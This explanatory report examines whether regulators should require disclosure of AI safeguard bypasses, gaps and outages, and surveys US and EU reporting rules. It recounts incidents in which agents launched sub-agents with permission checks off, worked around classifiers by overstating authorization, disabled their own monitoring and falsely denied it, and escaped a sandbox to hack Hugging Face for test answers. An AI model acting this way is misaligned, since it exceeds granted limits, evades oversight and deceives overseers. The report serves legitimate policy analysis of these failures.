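# Should regulators require disclosure of how often deployed AI safeguards were bypassed or unavailable?

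## What are deployed safeguards, and what would a disclosure rule count?

A deployed safeguard is a measure that limits harm while people use an AI model. A typical one is a classifier, a separate model that reads requests or answers and blocks or flags those in a forbidden category, such as help with a biological weapon. Other safeguards check who the user is, search stored conversations for misuse, or watch for unauthorized actions by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line.

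Developers base major decisions on these safeguards. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, rated its new models as highly capable in both hacking and biology, and justified releasing them by pointing to their safeguards. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reasoned similarly in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which explains that the company was adding blocking classifiers to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

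That reasoning holds only if the safeguards are running, they cover the right traffic, and users have not found a way to bypass them. Sometimes one of those conditions fails, and the policy question is whether regulators should require developers to report how often that happens.

### One request, layer by layer

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of how they handle requests such as a user asking a chatbot about growing a dangerous virus. The process is roughly the same at both companies, though the details differ.

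The first layer of safeguards is a check on the user's account. Most people get the default settings, but OpenAI runs trusted access programs that give verified security researchers and life-science organizations help it blocks for everyone else. It still monitors these users and blocks the most dangerous categories for them. OpenAI also announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model would refuse a wider range of hacking questions from accounts it rates as higher risk. Without an account check, a service would have to treat a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner alike, and the later layers would have no account to act against.

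Next, an input classifier screens the request. Anthropic sorted possible uses into prohibited ones, clearly acceptable ones, and acceptable ones that come close to the danger, then trained language models to tell them apart using artificial examples of each. At launch these classifiers covered only biological weapons. OpenAI works in two tiers. Fast classifiers pick out conversations that touch on biology or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model examines only those and blocks the high-risk answers. This saves computing power, but if the fast tier fails, the slow tier has nothing to examine. When input screening is missing, the request goes straight to the model, and only the model's own training could stop an answer before it starts.

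The third layer is refusal training, which teaches models to decline harmful requests. OpenAI trains biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same prompt. On a test set of severe biology requests, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, avoided an unsafe answer 94.3% of the time, slightly less often than its predecessor (95.8%). Without refusal training, a model would answer whatever the classifiers let through. Users can bypass refusal training, but a server fault can't take it offline because it is part of the model. A rule about unavailable safeguards would therefore mostly concern the layers around the model.

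An output classifier checks the model's answer as it is produced, because a harmless-looking question can draw out a harmful reply. For two of the three GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI added classifiers that track the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing each word. If the pattern looks dangerous, the system pauses the reply while a separate check decides whether to block it. OpenAI tested the whole monitoring system on deliberately hard cases, and it caught 94.8% of those in biology and 80.6% of those in cybersecurity. These results don't measure the failure rate in daily use, where most traffic is innocent and the model itself refuses many bad requests.

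Agents need a further check because they take actions as well as produce text. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), when outside customers use Astra, monitors check all of its tool use for unauthorized behavior. If a monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before the agent continues. For API customers, the task stops.

Some classifiers reroute a request instead of blocking it. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* gives the example of risky hacking requests, which may go to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic warns users of its stronger Fable models to expect high fallback rates even on some routine security work. The safeguard is working as intended in these cases, so a rule that counted fallbacks as failures would penalize companies with stricter safeguards.

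After a conversation ends, the developer can review the logs. Anthropic runs offline monitors that are more accurate than its live classifiers because they have more time and computing power. They cannot stop an answer the user has already read, but they let Anthropic estimate how often users get past the live classifiers, within the limits set by privacy and data-retention rules. Without log review, the harm in any single conversation would be the same, but the developer would find far fewer bypasses to report.

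The last layer is enforcement. When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may send it to deeper automated review, sometimes to a person, and can then restrict, suspend or ban it. Anthropic publishes case studies of this work, most recently in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026*, which covers operations the company disrupted over eight months in areas from scams to weapons development. Without enforcement, an attacker can keep trying until something works. OpenAI's plan for biology depends on preventing that. The company is less concerned about one reply getting past one layer, because it expects a real attacker to need repeated, tailored help and to run into refusals and bans along the way.

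The value of monitoring in general also depends on a timely response. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), monitoring supports detection and escalation more than it reduces risk directly. A monitor could run all year without interruption and achieve very little if nobody acted on its alerts.

### Two meanings of "bypassed"

From here on, a *bypass* means that somebody beat a safeguard while it was running. People also say a safeguard "was bypassed" when traffic went around it, but this section doesn't count that as a bypass. The usual method is a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The most worrying sort is a universal jailbreak, which works across most questions in a field. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing,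 often within hours, though they had inside information that real attackers would lack.

A *gap* is traffic that a safeguard was meant to cover but missed because of a fault or a wrong setting. For example, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that for eleven months, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on traffic from its human-feedback platforms. An *exemption* is traffic that the developer deliberately sends around a safeguard, for approved users or purposes. Microsoft, for instance, lets approved customers of its cloud AI service turn the content filters off, or set them to label harmful content without blocking it.

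Bypasses and gaps have to be counted differently. A developer can in principle count gaps and exemptions from its own records, because it knows (or can find out) which requests went through which checks. It cannot count bypasses that way. The classifier treats a successful jailbreak as an ordinary request, so the developer knows only about the ones that later turn up in log review, in a bug bounty (a program that pays outsiders for reporting flaws) or in the news. A *bypass rate* also needs a stated base. Successes per thousand test attacks and successes per million customer requests are different quantities, and a developer could easily quote whichever looks better. Fixing a jailbreak takes a better classifier, while fixing a gap may take only a corrected setting.

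Some events will involve both a bypass and a fault by the developer. In one test, OpenAI had an automatic reviewer deny an agent's command, then checked whether the agent would exploit a poor configuration to get around the reviewer. Astra never tried. If it had succeeded, the event would have counted as a bypass because the agent defeated a working check, but the developer would also have been at fault for the poor configuration. A sensible rule would require disclosure of both.

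### When the safeguard itself breaks

The effect of an unavailable safeguard depends on what the service does next. A *fail-open* system keeps answering without the safeguard. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes an example: if the filter is down or too slow, the customer's request still goes through unfiltered, and the response includes an error message saying so. A *fail-closed* system stops answering, as a chatbot would if it returned an error to everyone until its classifier came back. An hour-long classifier outage would leave an hour of traffic unprotected in a fail-open system but would only interrupt service in a fail-closed one, so a downtime figure is hard to interpret unless the developer also reports which way the system fails.

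A service can also run in *degraded mode*, with a safeguard weakened, delayed or replaced by a fallback. For example, a developer whose slow reasoning monitor is overloaded might rely on the fast topic classifier alone for an afternoon.

Two measures describe how much protection was in place. *Availability* is the share of the required time that a safeguard was working. An output classifier that is down for 7 hours and 12 minutes in a 30-day month has an availability of 99%. *Coverage* is the share of the traffic a safeguard was meant to check that it did check. If a wrong setting routes 30,000 of a million requests around the classifier, coverage is 97%, but availability may still be 100% because the classifier never went down.

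The coverage figure depends on what a safeguard was "meant to check". Microsoft's filter does not apply to audio models such as Whisper, so unfiltered audio is not a gap under Microsoft's own description of the product. The calculation also leaves out exempt customers. A developer that defined the scope of its safeguards narrowly could therefore report excellent coverage while a large part of its traffic went unscreened, so it would have to report a count of exemptions alongside the coverage figure.

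Companies currently tend to describe their coverage without giving a number. OpenAI describes its coverage as "all tool-using inference". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company extended its offline monitoring to "most other forms" of its own staff's use of frontier agents, where "most" could mean 55% or 99%.

### What a rule could ask for

A regulator could ask for this information in two ways. *Incident reporting* is a duty to report single events that meet a legal definition, such as a serious injury or a major security breach. *Indicator reporting* is a duty to report set measurements at regular intervals, whether or not anything went wrong. If a classifier misses 3% of its traffic for three months and nobody comes to any known harm, many definitions of an incident would require no report, but a quarterly coverage figure would show the problem.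 Indicators also let a regulator tell whether a company that filed no incident reports had a quiet year or wasn't looking. However, a coverage figure of 97% doesn't show whether the missing traffic came from schoolchildren doing homework or from a group working on a pathogen, so the regulator would still need a written account of the event to learn that.

The other choice is who sees the information. Public disclosure lets customers, researchers and rivals compare companies. A confidential report to a regulator can include details that would help attackers if published, such as which safeguard failed and on which product. OpenAI already divides its information this way. The safeguards chapter of the GPT-5.6 card is a public summary of an internal report and omits details that attackers could use. A rule could similarly require companies to publish totals and give the details to the regulator.

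Interest in a disclosure rule comes from how little outsiders know about safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, found only limited evidence on how well safeguards work across the many real uses of AI. It also found that developers "vary widely" in how much they share about their safeguards and monitoring, and that policymakers have limited access to information about how companies test and monitor for risks. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it does not endorse mandatory disclosure. As an example of the variation among developers, OpenAI publishes detection rates by subject, while the safety framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, mentioned input and output filters without tying them to any specific threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI's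 framework 19% for its deployment measures.

The question is whether a regulator should require developers to report, at fixed intervals and for each safeguard they rely on, how much time and traffic went without it, how much of that was deliberate, and how often users or agents are known to have defeated it. Supporters argue that developers who use a safeguard to justify a release should have to show that it is running, and that companies fix what they have to measure. Opponents reply that the rule would reward developers who look least hard for bypasses, help attackers choose targets, and take skilled staff away from the safeguards themselves. The first objection is serious for bypass counts but much weaker for gaps and outages, which developers can look up in their own records.

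## How have safeguards been switched off or missed in practice?

The best-documented failure of a deployed safeguard is the eleven-month gap in bioweapon screening on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, where paid workers talk to Claude models and rate their answers. Anthropic disclosed the gap on August 14, 2026, in the second of its Risk Reports, which assess the catastrophic risks of its models. The same report describes several smaller failures, and OpenAI described two of its own in October. Most of the cases below come from Anthropic, probably because it publishes more about its failures than other companies do. In August, The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

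### The feedback-platform gap

Anthropic first released a model protected by classifiers in May 2025, but the feedback platforms went without them until April 2026. In that time, about 50,000 people used the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges, or about 2,700 each. The large majority could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors, rather than Anthropic, had vetted these workers. Many of the vendors had no screening that could stop even the less skilled kind of attacker Anthropic worries about, roughly someone with a basic technical background who wants to make a known weapon.

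The cause was a single flag, a marker that controls how the system treats a request. This one switched off blocking, and Anthropic meant it for internal use only. It is presumably useful to employees who need to see how a model answers dangerous questions. But the vendors' traffic carried the flag too, so blocking was also off for 50,000 outsiders.

The same flag also switched off logging, which is why the gap was so hard to see. If the classifier had stopped blocking but still recorded what it would have blocked, anyone reading the log would have found dangerous requests that got answers. Instead, it recorded nothing from the feedback platforms and passed nothing on for review. 50,000 harmless workers would also have produced an empty log, so to find the gap somebody had to go back to the raw transcripts or compare the log with a separate count of the traffic.

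The gap was still open when Anthropic published its first risk report. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of individuals or small groups using its models to make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". Anthropic openly allows some users to work without the classifiers, and in February it listed manual vetting of those users among its protections, alongside the classifiers themselves. The feedback workers had neither. Anthropic admitted in August that the earlier report had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk at all, and it changed February's rating to "low". (Its rating for misalignment, the risk of harmful behavior by the models themselves, also went from "very low" to "low" in August, but because of incidents in cybersecurity tests.)

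It's hard to say how large this correction is because, as the blogger thezvi (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, labels like "low" and "very low" have no strict definition. More seriously, for six months anyone who relied on the February report, including any regulator, had a description of the safeguards that was wrong about 50,000 people, and apparently Anthropic didn't know this either.

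### What the later review can rule out

Anthropic then searched the transcripts it had kept. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message that people had sent through the platforms in the affected period for harmful biological content, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which workers attack a model on purpose and with permission. Staff read all of the remaining 62, plus a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clear misuse of a worrying kind, but a handful of the conversations could have served either a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

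Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's report, explains that meaningful help with a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. That is plausible, but a worker who kept the job for three months could hold a short conversation every day, and 2,700 exchanges per person leaves room for that, even if most were routine. Anthropic makes much the same point elsewhere in the August report, where it defends keeping customers' data for 30 days by arguing that weapons development spread over many requests can look harmless one request at a time.

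The 30 red-teaming transcripts support a weaker conclusion than the 62, because staff read only a sample. Under the statistical *rule of three*, if a random sample of *n* cases contains no bad ones, one can be about 95% confident that the true rate of bad cases is below 3/*n*. For 30 transcripts, the limit is 3/30, or 10%.

To see where the rule comes from, suppose 10% of the red-teaming transcripts were bad. Each random pick would have a 90% chance of being clean, and the chance of 30 clean picks in a row would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. A rate above 10% is therefore hard to reconcile with what staff found. A 5% rate is still consistent with it, because a sample of 30 would contain no bad transcripts about 21% of the time (0.95³⁰). If the 30 came from the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts, as seems likely, a 5% rate would mean about 19 of the 378 were bad.

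Red-teaming would have been a good place for an attacker to hide. Anthropic conceded in a footnote that before April 2026 a threat actor could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Because red-teamers are supposed to ask for dangerous things, a malicious one would leave transcripts that look like good work. Staff might not recognize them even after reading them, in which case the 10% limit is too optimistic. Reading all 378 would at least have removed the sampling uncertainty, and it would not have taken very long because most of the conversations were short.

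These figures exclude misuse that Sonnet 5 failed to flag. It screened only what people typed, so it could have missed harmful replies to harmless-looking questions. Reading more unflagged transcripts wouldn't help much. If staff had read 3,000 and found no misuse, the rule of three would put the rate of missed misuse below 0.1%, which would still allow up to 10,000 bad transcripts in ten million. For misuse this rare, testing the filter on examples already known to be bad is more useful, because it measures how often the filter misses them.

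A review can also start from an incomplete set of records. In a separate search, Anthropic looked for test runs in which a model had reached the live internet when it should not have. In August, it discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. It noticed only because staff were gathering material to share with METR, an independent evaluator. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan picked out. This found only the same four incidents. That result is reassuring, but Anthropic might never have run the wider search without METR's request.

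Anthropic wrote that finding the classifier gap implied an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The rest of the August report gives some support for this. Anthropic had set up filters to keep certain transcripts of misbehaving models out of its training data, but a wrong setting stopped them from working for several model generations. Those filters protect training, so they aren't deployed safeguards, but they also failed unnoticed. thezvi concluded that if someone claimed to have got past Anthropic's classifiers, there would be a good chance that they had gone around them without needing a jailbreak.

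### Failures that surfaced by tip or accident

In April 2026 an outsider tipped off Anthropic to a second problem with the feedback platforms. A few contractors at data-labeling vendors had used a flaw in one platform to get an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model, and had then used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons.

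Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned about it only through the tip, weeks after the access began. According to The Next Web, nobody took the model's weights (the files that make up the model) or reached customer data. The contractors bypassed an access check and reached a model that already had a gap in its protection, and each failure made the other more serious.

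In another incident, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster that held very sensitive resources. Anthropic did not log this employee's AI use or cover it with its offline monitors. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started further agents with their permission checks turned off, and these also ran without monitoring. Anthropic found out because one of them deleted a large number of other jobs on the cluster, and it might not have noticed a more careful agent.

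Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because the agent ran without the monitoring that would have recorded what it was doing. The company has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents from skipping their permission checks. By the end of August, it was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Anthropic acknowledged in its August report that monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of the sensitive clusters.

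Even when the monitors run, they check very different shares of the traffic. According to ai.rud.is, one monitor checks all output with extended reasoning from the most common agent tools. Another checks a quarter of the potentially consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use, and roughly 0.02% of everything else. Automated filters then cut the alerts to about 50 cases a week for human review. According to thezvi, this filtering reduces false alarms about 185-fold, but it also discards most of the real cases in two of the categories tested. Some sampling is reasonable, since checking everything takes a lot of computing power, but an agent described as "monitored" may have every step checked or only a 1-in-500 chance of being checked.

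Anthropic's monitors have since caught similar behavior. Its September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. In very rare cases, it launched further agents with permission checks disabled. The company found all of this behavior in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single outputs from the model) and judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task. In ten million monitored completions, 0.01% would be a thousand cases. That rate would not have included the agent that deleted the jobs, because nobody was monitoring it.

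On October 20, 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). One of the agents then falsely denied what it had done. OpenAI said the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents were pushing too hard to finish a job, but that it had no satisfying explanation. These cases count as bypasses because the monitoring was working until an agent interfered with it. They also complicate any reporting scheme, because such a bypass can damage the records a developer would use to count bypasses.

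A much milder fault affected one of Anthropic's defenses against distillation, the practice of training a rival model on another model's output. The defense shortens and rewrites the notes a model produces between actions to make them less useful for copying the model. For a few days after the launch of Fable 5, a bug made the defense less effective on one product. This is a clear example of degraded mode, and it was much shorter than the classifier gap, which lasted most of a year.

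These are only the failures that the companies chose to describe. Anthropic had a Claude model review the August report before publication. The model's review criticized the full redaction of one incident, which it described as among the most informative about how the models behave. Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair and published the report with the incident still redacted. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can demand an outside review of these reports, had not asked for one.

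### Would a periodic figure have exposed them earlier?

Regular availability or coverage figures would have helped least in the case of OpenAI's two agents. If an agent turns a monitor off, the availability figure drops, provided the agent can't interfere with the measurement. If the agent only makes the monitor less sensitive, it still runs on all the traffic, so both figures can stay at 100%. Either way, the developer needs an alarm within minutes, and a quarterly figure would come too late. The false denial is also a reason not to base any count on what agents report about themselves.

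A coverage figure would probably also have missed the stolen API key, because it measures whether requests went through the checks, not whether the sender was authorized. The two weeks of access to Mythos Preview could also have begun and ended between two quarterly reports. But a coverage figure might have shown that the vendors' platforms had no biological classifiers. If Anthropic had fixed that earlier, the contractors would still have gained access, but to a better-protected model.

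Whether disclosure would have revealed the monitoring gap in the case of the agent that deleted the jobs depends on what the developer counts. Anthropic did not log the employee's AI use, so a figure based on logged requests would have left it out and made the safeguards look better than they were. A better measure would have been the share of employees with access to sensitive clusters whose agents Anthropic monitored, which would have been below 100% before the deletion. That number would not have predicted the deletion, but it would have shown where an agent could do damage unseen. A rule limited to products sold to customers would not have covered this case, because the agent was working inside the company.

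An availability figure works well for faults like the distillation bug, as long as the developer has to include hours in degraded mode. But the bug lasted only a few days, so outsiders relying on a quarterly figure would mostly have learned about it after it was over.

The feedback-platform gap is the case where a periodic figure could have made a real difference, but only if it showed classifier coverage for each platform. An availability figure would not have revealed the gap, because the classifiers were working normally for other traffic. A single coverage figure for the whole company might not have revealed it either. If Anthropic had handled 20 billion exchanges in those eleven months (an invented number), the 133 million that were not covered would have lowered its coverage to 99.3%, which looks good. A separate figure for this platform would have been 0%. With quarterly reporting,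 it could have appeared around October 2025, six months before the gap closed.

Even then, Anthropic would have had to count the platform. It had left the feedback platforms out of its risk assessment in February, and the traffic was flagged as internal, so an honest employee compiling the figure could easily have left the platform out again. The safer method is to count all the traffic the models handle, independently of the classifiers, and list every exclusion with its size. By April 2026, Anthropic's list would have included 133 million "internal" exchanges from about 50,000 people the company had never vetted.

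## What must AI developers report now, and what do they volunteer?

Anthropic disclosed the feedback-platform gap voluntarily. No US state law required a report, and European rules would have called for a confidential update to the regulator at most. Four sets of rules govern, or will soon govern, what the largest developers must report about catastrophic risks: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, and the EU's AI Act with its Code of Practice. All four require incident reporting, but none requires a coverage figure, an availability figure or a bypass rate, though an early draft of the EU code proposed percentages for a different kind of protection.

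### What the state laws require

SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. "Large" developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue, face stricter duties. According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
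2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit the behavior.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed.

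A developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the Office must include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A developer could meet these requirements without mentioning which safeguards should have prevented the incident or whether they were on.

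The public won't see these reports, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office must produce a yearly report with anonymized totals. Those totals could be zero even if safeguards had failed repeatedly without hurting anyone.

SB 53 requires some disclosures even when no incident has occurred. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model, and large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments. The report describes the model at launch, and the developer doesn't have to publish a new report if a classifier fails a month later.

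The closest thing to indicator reporting in SB 53 is a requirement that large developers send the Office a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. But the law doesn't prescribe any measurements for these summaries, and a company that made no assessment in a given quarter would have nothing to summarize. The summaries also don't cover customer traffic.

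Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for lab staff, explains that the promises in a framework are legally binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. If a company promised to run its bioweapon classifiers on all traffic and then didn't, it could be fined. But the state would have to find out first, and the company has no duty to report its own violation.

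New York and Illinois copied much of this, with shorter deadlines:

| Rules | In force from | Incident reports go to | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | A state oversight office | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | State emergency agency and attorney general | 72 hours |
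| EU Code of Practice | August 2025, enforced from August 2026 | European AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. New York and Illinois, with their shorter deadlines, will therefore get the same few reports as California, only sooner.

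Illinois adds that the 72-hour reporting period starts when a developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) lists failure to report an incident among the grounds for fines, which reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act takes effect in January 2027, but it isn't clear when incident reporting begins. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) seems to put the start in January 2028.

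The annual independent audit is the Illinois provision most likely to expose a gap that the company has missed. From 2028, auditors with expertise in frontier-model safety will assess large developers' internal controls and whether the developers substantially comply with the act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. If a framework promised that a classifier covers all traffic, a good auditor could compare the classifier's records with an independent count of requests. But an auditor might only read the policy and interview the people responsible for it. The developer must publish a high-level summary of the audit, which need not include any coverage figure.

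Routine updates are unlikely to change any of this. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, but not the definition of a critical safety incident. The law also lets California designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter incident-reporting standards, which developers could then comply with instead. That federal rule could also require coverage figures, but it would not have to.

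### How far the EU rules go

The AI Act's safety duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Companies can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta declined to sign the Code and has to show by other means that it complies. It may therefore receive more requests for information from the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models.

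Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market, or up to 15 business days later if it provides an interim report. The report must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also describe every safety mitigation and its limitations, and compare the model's risk when the mitigations are in place to its risk when testers draw out everything it can do. This comparison shows how heavily the developer's justification depends on its safeguards.

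The developer then has to update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, unless an exception applies, such as the model not having changed. The timing resembles indicator reporting, but the developer doesn't have to include any particular operating figure. The Code comes closest to requiring one in an appendix on testing, under which developers evaluating their mitigations must take into account how far these "are or have been circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". This covers both bypasses and safeguards that someone has switched off. However, a developer could probably satisfy the requirement with a few paragraphs of description, and it applies to evaluations of a model, not to a running record of its traffic.

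The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The first report covers basic facts such as the dates, the victims and the chain of events. The root-cause analysis, which must include any failures or circumventions of safeguards, can come later. The developer sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. So the AI Office should learn about a safeguard failure that contributed to a serious incident, which is more than California's four facts would reveal.

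Most of this stays confidential. Developers publish summaries of their Model Reports only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove details that would weaken a safeguard or reveal commercial secrets. The Code doesn't require them to publish incident reports.

Signatories were supposed to follow the Code from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2026. It can now demand documents and further information, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to restrict or withdraw one. The AI Act sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office could therefore ask a developer how much of its traffic a classifier had covered, if it needed the answer to assess compliance. Officials could start with the detailed description of safety mitigations that developers must keep for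 ten years after release. But they couldn't learn from a description of how a filter is supposed to work that it was off on a particular platform, so they would still have to think to ask about each platform. Those inquiries would take staff, and the independent experts who chaired the Code's drafting recommended expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people.

### The indicators that Europe dropped

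The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), written by the same chairs, contained sample "key performance indicators" for many of its commitments. Some covered only whether a company had a policy or had appointed a risk officer, but a few were quantitative. One was the percentage of access points to unreleased model weights that had the specified security controls, with a target of 100%. Another was the percentage of copies of those weights that had the full set of protections. A company that had fully protected 38 of its 40 copies would have reported 95%.

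These are coverage figures, but for protection against theft. The draft had no indicators for incident reporting or for the commitment on safety mitigations, which included filters on a model's inputs and outputs. The drafters wrote that the absence of an indicator was "not a definitive decision" and came from a lack of time.

Three months later, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) removed all the indicators and said not to expect any in the final version. Its drafting plan explained only that the chairs had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. The Commission's announcement, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), mentioned feedback, a more streamlined structure and the need for flexibility as the technology changes, but not the indicators. According to Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the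 third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, the drafters moved some of the indicators into the main text.

Lobbying may have played a part. One submission in the German Bundestag's lobby register asked for the indicators to be as "streamlined and outcome oriented as possible", and warned that redundant requirements could divert resources from safety. It objected in particular to requiring developers to commit a specific percentage of engineering hours. That objection is fair, since a company can spend many hours on safety and achieve little. It's much weaker when applied to the percentage of protected copies, which is about as close to an outcome as a security indicator gets.

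The drafters also stated the principle of avoiding unnecessary proxy metrics, and they wanted the AI Office to watch for measures that companies could circumvent. But that principle was already in the second draft, alongside the indicators, so it can't fully explain why they dropped them. They most likely did so as part of a general effort to simplify a long document. They did not argue that coverage percentages were impossible to measure, so the removal is weak evidence against a future rule requiring them.

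The Code's second draft encouraged developers to report near misses, and a later submission in the German Bundestag's lobby register proposed removing near-miss reporting and limiting the scope to confirmed serious incidents. The final Code has no separate duty to report a near miss, but a near miss can still prompt a developer to update its Model Report, and a serious incident report should include data on related near misses.

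### Testing the laws on the Hugging Face breach

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own agents, built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could hack. For the test, researchers had turned off the production classifiers that block high-risk hacking and confined the agents to an isolated environment without internet access. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then hacked Hugging Face to get the test answers.

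Turning off the classifiers was a defensible exemption, because a test of hacking ability won't reveal much if a filter blocks the hacking. The escape from the sandbox was a bypass, and the sandbox failed when outsiders depended on it more for protection because the classifiers were off.

According to Arnold and Llerena, state law arguably did not require OpenAI to report any of this. Only California's law was in force, but all three state laws share a definition, so the answer would be the same under each. Three of the categories require harm, and they don't apply because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. The remaining category, deception, applies only if several conditions are all met.

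For the incident to qualify, the models must have used deceptive techniques against their developer. They got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen information, which could count as deception. But they may just have used every available means to solve the task, and the public accounts don't show whether they tried to hide what they were doing.

The deception must also have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. This condition is arguably met because, as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, the evaluation was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company. It used a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure hacking skill on a specific task in a controlled environment.

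Finally, the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to satisfy. The breach fell far short of causing 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Better autonomous hacking makes a catastrophe more likely, but so do most improvements in AI models.

A state lawyer could dispute that last point. Unsupervised cyberattacks and evading the developer's control are two of the three routes to catastrophe that SB 53 names, and these agents did both. On this reading, the deception condition is the harder one to meet, because breaking out of a sandbox isn't deceptive in itself. The law could be read either way, but in practice OpenAI would have made the initial decision about whether to report, and it had a respectable argument for not doing so. Arnold and Llerena also see a circularity, because working out whether a model deceived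 anyone or became more dangerous often takes the information that a report is supposed to provide.

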